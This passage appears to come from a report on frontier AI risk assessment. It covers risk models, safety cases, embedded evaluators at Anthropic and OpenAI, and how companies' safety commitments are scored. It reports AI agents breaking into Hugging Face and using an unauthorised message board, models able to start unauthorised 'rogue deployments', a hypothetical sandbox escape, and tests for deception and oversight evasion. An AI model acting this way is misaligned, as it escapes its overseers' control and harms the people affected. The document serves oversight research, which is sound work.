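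The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the modelled risk fell. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowered the average by leaving out some very costly outcomes. The fall may therefore be partly an artefact of the method, and is not a sound basis for concluding that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

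Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, and their probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. When the team combined all the factors, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts understate the risk. The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had ignored it.

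Neither test measures social engineering, the skill of deceiving people, so the phishing estimates rely on performance on hacking problems, which require a different ability. The risk models also assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their protection, which could make the risk look too high. The estimates for current AI could instead be too low, because they predate Astra and its Critical rating in cybersecurity.

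Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. That is reasonable given how much the estimates depend on who makes them. Publishing the figures is still worthwhile because other experts can challenge particular numbers.

Cybersecurity is also one of the easier subjects for this method. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident data, whereas experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find, which would make the cyber data less useful as a baseline. Researchers may then have to rely on uplift trials instead.

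A more detailed model could include defences and other factors that affect several steps at once, but it would need many more estimates. In a Bayesian network, which represents how each factor depends on others, a factor with ten yes-or-no inputs needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also need extensions to represent loops, such as attackers changing their methods in response to new defences.

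### A small safety case

A safety case uses evidence of this kind to argue for a specific conclusion. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to fields such as healthcare, high-rise buildings and vehicles that use machine learning. The writer states a main claim, divides it into sub-claims and links each to evidence. OpenAI has proposed a version for training runs, but the structure is easier to follow for a small, clearly bounded use.

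Suppose a company wants its coding assistant to fix bugs in a copy of one internal project for three months. The assistant has no direct internet access, and an engineer must approve each change before it enters the live project. The main claim is that this use will not permanently destroy any company data. This claim depends on three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence the company needs | What would be missing |
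|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot reach anything outside the copy | Attack tests on the sandbox and every service connected to it | Nobody tested the shared service for installing software |
| Engineers will reject destructive changes | A trial in which staff hide destructive changes among ordinary ones | Reviewers were tested only on obvious mistakes |
| Staff can restore lost data | A recent, complete restoration from backup | Backups exist, but nobody has tried to restore them |

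The whole case would fail because the shared service had not been tested. If the assistant could escape through that service, it might delete data that no engineer was reviewing and that the project's backups did not include, even if engineers carefully reviewed the project's code.

The other two gaps have a different effect because review and backups protect against the same problem. If reviewers miss a destructive change, staff can still restore the data, so the main claim can hold despite weak evidence about the reviewers. It can also hold with untested backups if there is very strong evidence that reviewers reject every destructive change, but it cannot hold with both gaps. Even one gap might be enough to undermine the claim if the live project has permission to delete its own backups, since a single bad change could then destroy both the data and the backups.

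The case does not depend on the assistant behaving well. A test showing that it rarely attempts deletions would add reassurance, but the company could do without the test if the other evidence was strong. The case also applies only to this use, so staff have to re-examine it if the company gives the assistant internet access in the second month or replaces it with a more capable model.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a case a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types, all of which could apply to the claim about the sandbox. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of the assistant reaching the internet. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a discovery that the testers used the wrong sandbox settings. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not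 follow even if the evidence is sound. For example, a sandbox that withstood every attack the testers knew about could still fail against a new one.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a table of doubts about it. One is that two claims about a model's inability to cause harm rely on the same indirect form of testing, so they do not provide independent support. Another, still open, is that continued use of an AI agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. This doubt has a high rating in the table, which lists it as one that better evidence or arguments cannot resolve.

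Some of the doubts would have defeated the case if it had relied only on the model's inability to cause harm. They matter less because the case also relies on oversight and other safeguards. But if no evidence can resolve a doubt, the company has to decide whether to limit the use further, accept the uncertainty openly or not go ahead.

A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. Its writers may overlook an important hazard, and a company seeking approval has an incentive to look harder for supporting evidence than for reasons its argument might fail. Jackson and colleagues also point out that safety cases are not designed to cover every risk or to estimate likelihood. They recommend using risk models as evidence within safety cases, so that each method partly makes up for the other's gaps.

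### Can methods from aviation and nuclear power work for AI?

The main objection to these methods is that AI lacks the stable designs and failure records of aviation and nuclear power. An AI developer may change its model several times a year, and users can apply it to tasks that nobody anticipated. The Frontier Model Forum cites the lack of failure records as an argument against numerical limits. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that people in established fields often know what could go wrong and have models of how frequently it happens, while some harms from frontier AI may be ones that nobody has yet imagined and so can't be assigned a probability.

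Carlucci and colleagues decided not to estimate the probability of loss of control because there was no agreed way to divide the scenario into steps, no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and no mature test of how models tend to behave. An analyst could still ask experts for estimates and multiply them, but the result would mainly reflect the experts' assumptions.

Nuclear safety analysts also rely on judgement where records are inadequate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US nuclear regulator's use of expert estimates as a precedent for AI, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on the same experience. The precedent supports asking experts in a structured way, but it does not make their answers about AI as reliable, because nuclear experts have much more evidence about the systems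 they judge.

Analysts can also adapt the methods to make weaker claims. The framework in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* places risks in broad bands instead of giving each an exact probability, and assessors record their assumptions and uncertainty, as Jackson and colleagues explain. Assessors also search systematically through a model's abilities, knowledge, access to the outside world and possible areas of impact. This search may reveal hazards they would miss if they started from familiar disasters, but it cannot guarantee a complete list.

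Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it clarifies assumptions and exposes missing evidence. This argument is convincing as long as developers do not treat the finished risk model as proof that a risk is low. For example, a company can see that nobody has tested a shared service or that no one has clear authority to stop an AI model, and it can fix both problems immediately without knowing the probability of a disaster.

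## Independent evaluators and their access to AI companies

Outside evaluators have less to gain than the developer from a favourable safety case, but they can judge only what the developer lets them see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, says that most of them have tested checkpoints through a programming interface, without access to the systems in which the developer trains and uses its models. In 2026 several developers began to let evaluators see more.

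### Four forms of outside review

| Form of review | What evaluators work with | What they can find out | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | A checkpoint or a finished model | What the model can do and how it responds | How the company uses the model internally and whether staff act on warnings |
| Reviewing a risk report | The company's written argument, sometimes with unpublished evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence the company did not collect or share |
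| Assessing a whole company | Internal models and information about how the company uses and oversees them | Risks that depend on the model, its safeguards and the staff together | Records the company did not provide, and later changes |
| Embedding staff | Internal systems, documents and employees, usually in the company's offices | How safeguards and procedures work in practice | Whatever the agreement excludes or the evaluators have no time to examine |

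OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed how well the model could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. They also looked for deception and attempts to get around oversight. The teams used their own methods so could find problems that OpenAI's staff had not thought to test for.

A developer may still be changing its safeguards while outsiders test them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Even a perfect test of a model would also reveal little about the company developing it. The Hugging Face breach depended on a shared internal service and on a warning that did not reach the right people, and nobody could have found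 either by prompting the model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in October 2025, according to METR's list of its work. Such a report presents the company's argument about how likely its model is to undermine the company's work or oversight. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. That section covers the danger of a catastrophe if Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automated AI research.

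For the March review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report, dated 11 February, and a revised version on 3 March. METR published a review of each version and an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed. It also reviewed two versions of the section on automated research. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how METR's opinion changed when Anthropic revised its text, and whether the original argument had needed correcting.

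METR's evidence for the updated May review included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers cannot check the five passages, but METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on unpublished evidence.

A reviewer with this much access can find a weak inference or ask for missing evidence, but is less able to detect a false answer, because Anthropic's staff supply both the report and the replies. The review also follows the questions Anthropic chose, so if Anthropic had overlooked a way for its models to cause harm, METR would have had to think of it without seeing the systems involved.

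Reviews of this kind can also fall behind the models a company is using. When METR published its May review, Anthropic had been using a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, for months. A sound argument about Opus 4.6 may not apply to a model with stronger hacking abilities.

### The Frontier Risk Report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers 16 February to 16 March and assesses misalignment risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. An evaluator who tests only models close to release might never see these systems.

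Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, said the main conclusion was that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". In a rogue deployment, a model operates without the company's permission, for example to obtain more computing power for its own goals.

METR's finding is serious, but it concerns only a "minimal" unauthorised operation. Starting a small operation is easier than keeping it going once staff start looking for it, and much easier than causing a catastrophe. Evidence that a model has a motive also doesn't establish how often it would act on it. METR reached the same finding for four companies with different models and staff, so it is hard to dismiss as one company's carelessness.

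The companies could ask METR to leave confidential material out of the public report. METR wrote that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the text. This statement is more useful than a count of redactions, because removing even one sentence could hide the main evidence.

The assessment covered one month, but developers can change a model or its safeguards within days. METR carried out a second exercise between August and October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes that evaluators analyse each company's internal incidents and check whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. They would also assess whether the company's agents could do serious harm undetected, and estimate how much AI is speeding up its own research.

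### The first evaluators inside the companies

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, so even a small team can find problems that a company's staff have missed.

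The second assessment followed the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, so the three had at most 18 working days on site between them.

The three evaluators could not question the model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had far too much material to read themselves. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

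More staff would help, but no team could read every record of what a company's AI agents do. Suppose the agents complete a million tasks and seriously misbehave in ten of them. Evaluators who read the records of 1,000 tasks chosen at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the ten, so they have to use software to choose which records to read. If they rely on alerts from the company's own monitors, they will mostly find behaviour the monitors have already caught, so they also need to search the raw records with their own tools.

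Evaluators who work inside the company can also examine sensitive systems without copies leaving the building, and they can ask the engineer who built a system about an unexpected result. If they are already there when an incident occurs, they do not first have to negotiate access and learn how everything works. Regulators in nuclear power, banking and meat production already inspect companies on site.

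Evaluators with access to a company may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, find something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to a lawsuit, and take up busy staff's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators can take off site, agreeing publication rules in advance and appointing staff to coordinate the visit. These measures reduce the problems without hiding evidence from the evaluators, so they are a better response than refusing access.

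### How the new programmes compare

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

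OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will use interpretability tools to study models during training.

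The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two at OpenAI whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing, under the chief executive's September commitment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to internal risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
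| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion with others | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
| Publication | No company veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two public reports | One public report, without results on internal-only models |
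| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR has the broadest access of the three, but that access excludes model architecture. If a dispute like the one over Astra's chain of thought arose over a Claude model, METR could test how well monitors read the model's reasoning but could not examine its design to find out why they were failing.

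Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions the team will investigate. The first is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The others are whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people working full-time for four months would have about 500 person-days, far more than the three investigators had after the breach.

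Under an unusual rule, Apollo also cannot publish anything important that an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but it could also exclude information that evaluators can only discover through interviews, such as an unrecorded warning that an employee gave in a meeting. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

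The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is a greater limitation for the public. If Transluce found signs of dangerous behaviour in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, it could not publish them. It would give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, but OpenAI's customers and other possible victims would not learn of them.

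In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected the conclusions. This lets readers judge the report's limits. It also gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests, since an unexplained refusal would look bad in public.

### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

Anthropic's chief executive committed to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to that. It is credible on this point because it has seen the agreement and has no obvious reason to make its own work look less authoritative.

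OpenAI acknowledged that its plan for METR was less extensive than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment. METR would ideally like evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities only within the selected training run and the agreed access. Apollo says OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons.

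Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's Slack messages. In her view, employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

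The missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach support her argument. An evaluator who could read the relevant staff discussions might have connected the agents' message board with the security incident in early July. If evaluators had to name the right employee and wait for approval, they would already need to know much of what they were trying to find out. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to show outsiders every private message, but it could give them access to the channels where staff discuss monitoring, incidents and training.

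OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

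The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start with a small pilot, but not the gap between the pilot and Altman's promise, because Anthropic had announced broader access a month earlier without such standards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to its obligations under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

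Judging by the published terms, Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI had not kept its promise by the end of November. It could still do so. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not finalised the details.

### Who pays and who selects the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to publish a damaging finding. Transluce is therefore not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which means they cannot hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

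An evaluator that refuses payment from an AI company can still have a conflict of interest, because it needs continued access and the company decides whether to invite it back. It also needs money for salaries, and a small non-profit that raises its own funds may stay independent but have too few people for the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for urgent research into payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. One possibility is a common fund that several developers pay into and an independent body distributes, so that no company could punish a critical evaluator by withholding its fee.

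Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. OpenAI's approval is also required for each Transluce employee who will work there, and it can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use them to exclude a persistent critic. If the company had to give the evaluator's employer a written reason for each rejection, the employer could challenge weak reasons.

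Existing relationships make independence harder to judge. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on research into training models not to scheme against their developers, so it knows OpenAI's methods but may have to assess techniques it helped study. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it deserves less weight than an independent audit.

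Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company they audit. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and similar waiting periods. The paper also recommends standard contract terms, so that a company cannot look for an evaluator willing to accept weaker ones. Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if developers followed its advice. That is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but most of them would restrict evaluators as well as developers.

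Another problem is that few organisations are qualified to do this work. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, assessed four companies, investigated OpenAI's breach and placed staff at Anthropic, and it plans further work at OpenAI. Its experience makes it better at each task, and it can compare companies in ways few others can. But if METR's methods missed a certain kind of failure, several companies could receive the same false reassurance. Using different evaluators for some of the work would reduce that risk.

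### Who controls publication

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for independent evaluators, with different publication rights. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without permission, but Anthropic can require redactions. The highest level adds access similar to an employee's, and METR was the only evaluator at that level in October.

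SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic can decide whether the review is made public. Anthropic allowed SecureBio to publish a pilot review of the previous report. There is good reason to check biology reviews before publication, because a detailed finding could help an attacker. That justifies redacting dangerous details, but not a right to block the entire review. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

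Before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic had since become more open. The disagreement is hard to avoid because a detail that would help a competitor may also be essential evidence of a risk. For example, a company could object to publishing how it trained a model when that training caused the model to misbehave.

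Charnock and colleagues recommend giving companies a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator controls the text and states whether the redactions affect the conclusions. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to this. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can do the same if OpenAI's restrictions have a meaningful effect, but the restricted category of "other non-public information" could cover almost everything Transluce's staff see.

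*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay is necessary if publishing a flaw would let someone exploit it. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company ignored its own procedure, because disclosing that would not help an attacker. A fixed deadline for repairs, with extensions only for specific dangers, would prevent a company from postponing an embarrassing report indefinitely.

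### Time, numbers and the power to act

Anthropic compared its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs disagreed, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He added that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure.

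Krell is right that six people cannot examine everything, but they do not need to if they choose the activities with the most serious possible consequences and examine those closely, as the METR employee did in three weeks in March. Their report would then support conclusions about the parts they examined, and they should list in it the important parts they did not reach. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to host it.

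Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, what the terms of the agreement are, what they publish, how long the assessment lasts, when it takes place, and what happens if the company does not resolve a serious concern.

One recommendation is continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents. A company knows the dates of a six-week visit in advance and could postpone risky work until it ends. Even an honest company may make its most important change a week after the visit. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a fix still works after the next model arrives. Unannounced visits are another option, and would make it harder for a company to prepare a misleading account.

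The paper recommends that a senior employee be responsible for responding to unresolved concerns, and that evaluators be able to take them to the board or another oversight body. Transluce can already take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or contact the committee directly. The paper also says developers should publish which recommendations they accept and report on their progress. As these assessments mature, it says, evaluators should be able to take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails. None of the terms described for the 2026 programmes gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release.

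Access can never completely remove the need to trust the company, because evaluators may not know that a record or a model exists. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make this limit clear. At the lowest level, which they consider the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company more broadly. Only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

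## How practice compares with stated commitments

Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access was specific enough for outsiders to see that OpenAI had not kept it by the end of November. Many other safety commitments are harder to check. A company's practice can fall short of its promises, or seem to, in four ways. The table illustrates them with a company that uses AI agents internally.

| Gap | What the company promises | What happens |
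|---|---|---|
| The promise is too vague to test | To monitor its agents "as appropriate" | It monitors one agent in ten, and nobody can say whether that is enough |
| The company breaks the promise | To monitor every agent | It leaves some agents unmonitored |
| The company weakens the promise before it applies | To monitor every agent once agents can work alone for a day | Its agents get close to that point, and it changes "every" to "most" |
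| Nobody outside can verify the practice | To monitor every agent | It says it does, but no outsider has seen the records |

Vague commitments and inaccessible records need different remedies. An auditor cannot test whether a company acted "as appropriate", however much access the company grants, and precise wording is of little use if nobody can see the records. Counting broken promises would also favour the companies with the weakest policies, because a company that promises little will rarely break its word.

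### What the scoring studies found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written promises of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement, so companies can dispute individual scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

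A company that adopted the highest-scoring practice already in use at any company for each criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median and well above Anthropic's score. The difference from the median was largest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent and the median was 20. For risk analysis and evaluation, the figures were 39 and 17.

Many of the scores are low because the promises are vague. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also scored close to zero on plans for finding unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

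A low score does not mean that a company has broken its commitments, because the criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. The 54 per cent figure is also based on what companies wrote, so it shows that at least one company was willing to commit to each practice, but not that the practice worked.

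The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as written policy. For the July edition, seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower protection and responses to safety incidents. The Institute gathered this evidence up to 3 June. The table compares the overall grades with those from 2025. The numerical scores for summer 2025 come from the Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). On this scale, an F is 0, a C is 2.0 and an A+ is 4.3.

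| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

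Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's latest score of 2.28 earned it a C, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Institute also added two indicators for 2026, on safety incidents and military use, so the editions are not strictly comparable. xAI's fall is harder to dismiss because its score dropped by almost half in a year and the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

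The grades also depend on who gives them. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns.

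The reviewers graded companies against absolute standards, which may be much higher than what a company has promised. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes one reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. A company without this proof may be taking an unacceptable risk, but it has not necessarily broken a promise.

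Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

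The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time than the others. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some signatories largely do not develop models, and others may have kept their security measures private to avoid helping attackers, so a zero does not necessarily mean that a company left valuable models unprotected.

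In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safety practices for advanced AI, assessed how prepared five companies were for a model that tries to escape human control. It looked for a containment plan, which Inc. Russia describes as a protocol prepared in advance. The plan should specify which permissions staff will withdraw, who can keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut it down completely.

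Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Guidelight scored AI developers on six priority practices from its own standard, using only public material. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, while Anthropic and Meta came last. OpenAI had no formal published plan for future incidents, but it had repeatedly stopped work after security incidents and described what had to happen before the work resumed. Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, linked OpenAI's improved score to the Hugging Face breach, after which the company disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models. OpenAI therefore gained credit partly because a serious failure had forced it to show how it responds, and a company that had avoided such an incident would have had less to show.

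### Why a disclosure score is not a safety score

Most of these scores depend on what companies publish. The Institute also surveys the companies, but only five of the nine responded. Companies object that they do more than they disclose. A Google spokesperson said Guidelight's report did not reflect all of Google's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether the company had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had such a plan and referred to its existing system for assessing risks. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting a model's permissions or taking it offline, and had used that process.

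The companies are right that an unpublished plan may still exist. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised the White House to publish evidence. Fully disclosing security measures could also help attackers, but Google could have said whether it had a plan without revealing anything dangerous. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report listing what they did to meet each part. A company could then describe its progress without publishing the details of its defences.

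Another reason for silence, according to privacy and AI lawyer Lily Li, is that people could sue a company for false advertising if it breaks a very specific public promise. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer vague wording, but this gives the public little reason to trust the promise.

Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, has a different objection to the Institute's index. It argues that publishing weights lets customers add the controls they need and lets independent researchers examine the models. But customers can also remove Mistral's built-in controls, so Mistral still needs to assess what its models could do without them. Publishing the weights also does not explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework.

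Disclosure can also make a company look safer than it is. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that a good disclosure score does not show how a model will behave or resist attacks in a particular setting. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the 2026 index, which used evidence gathered until about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The index did identify a relevant weakness by recommending that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely within the company. But the reviewers could not have known that staff had already seen agents using an unauthorised message board.

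Outsiders know least about how developers use their models internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Public documents could not confirm this claim or a company's denial of it.

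### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment that meet the company's High standard (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions*, 2025). The framework gives examples, such as an AI monitor that supervises an agent's actions, but does not require any particular safeguard.

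The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of failing to meet this requirement. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI acknowledged in its own safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company replied that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement to apply only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate.

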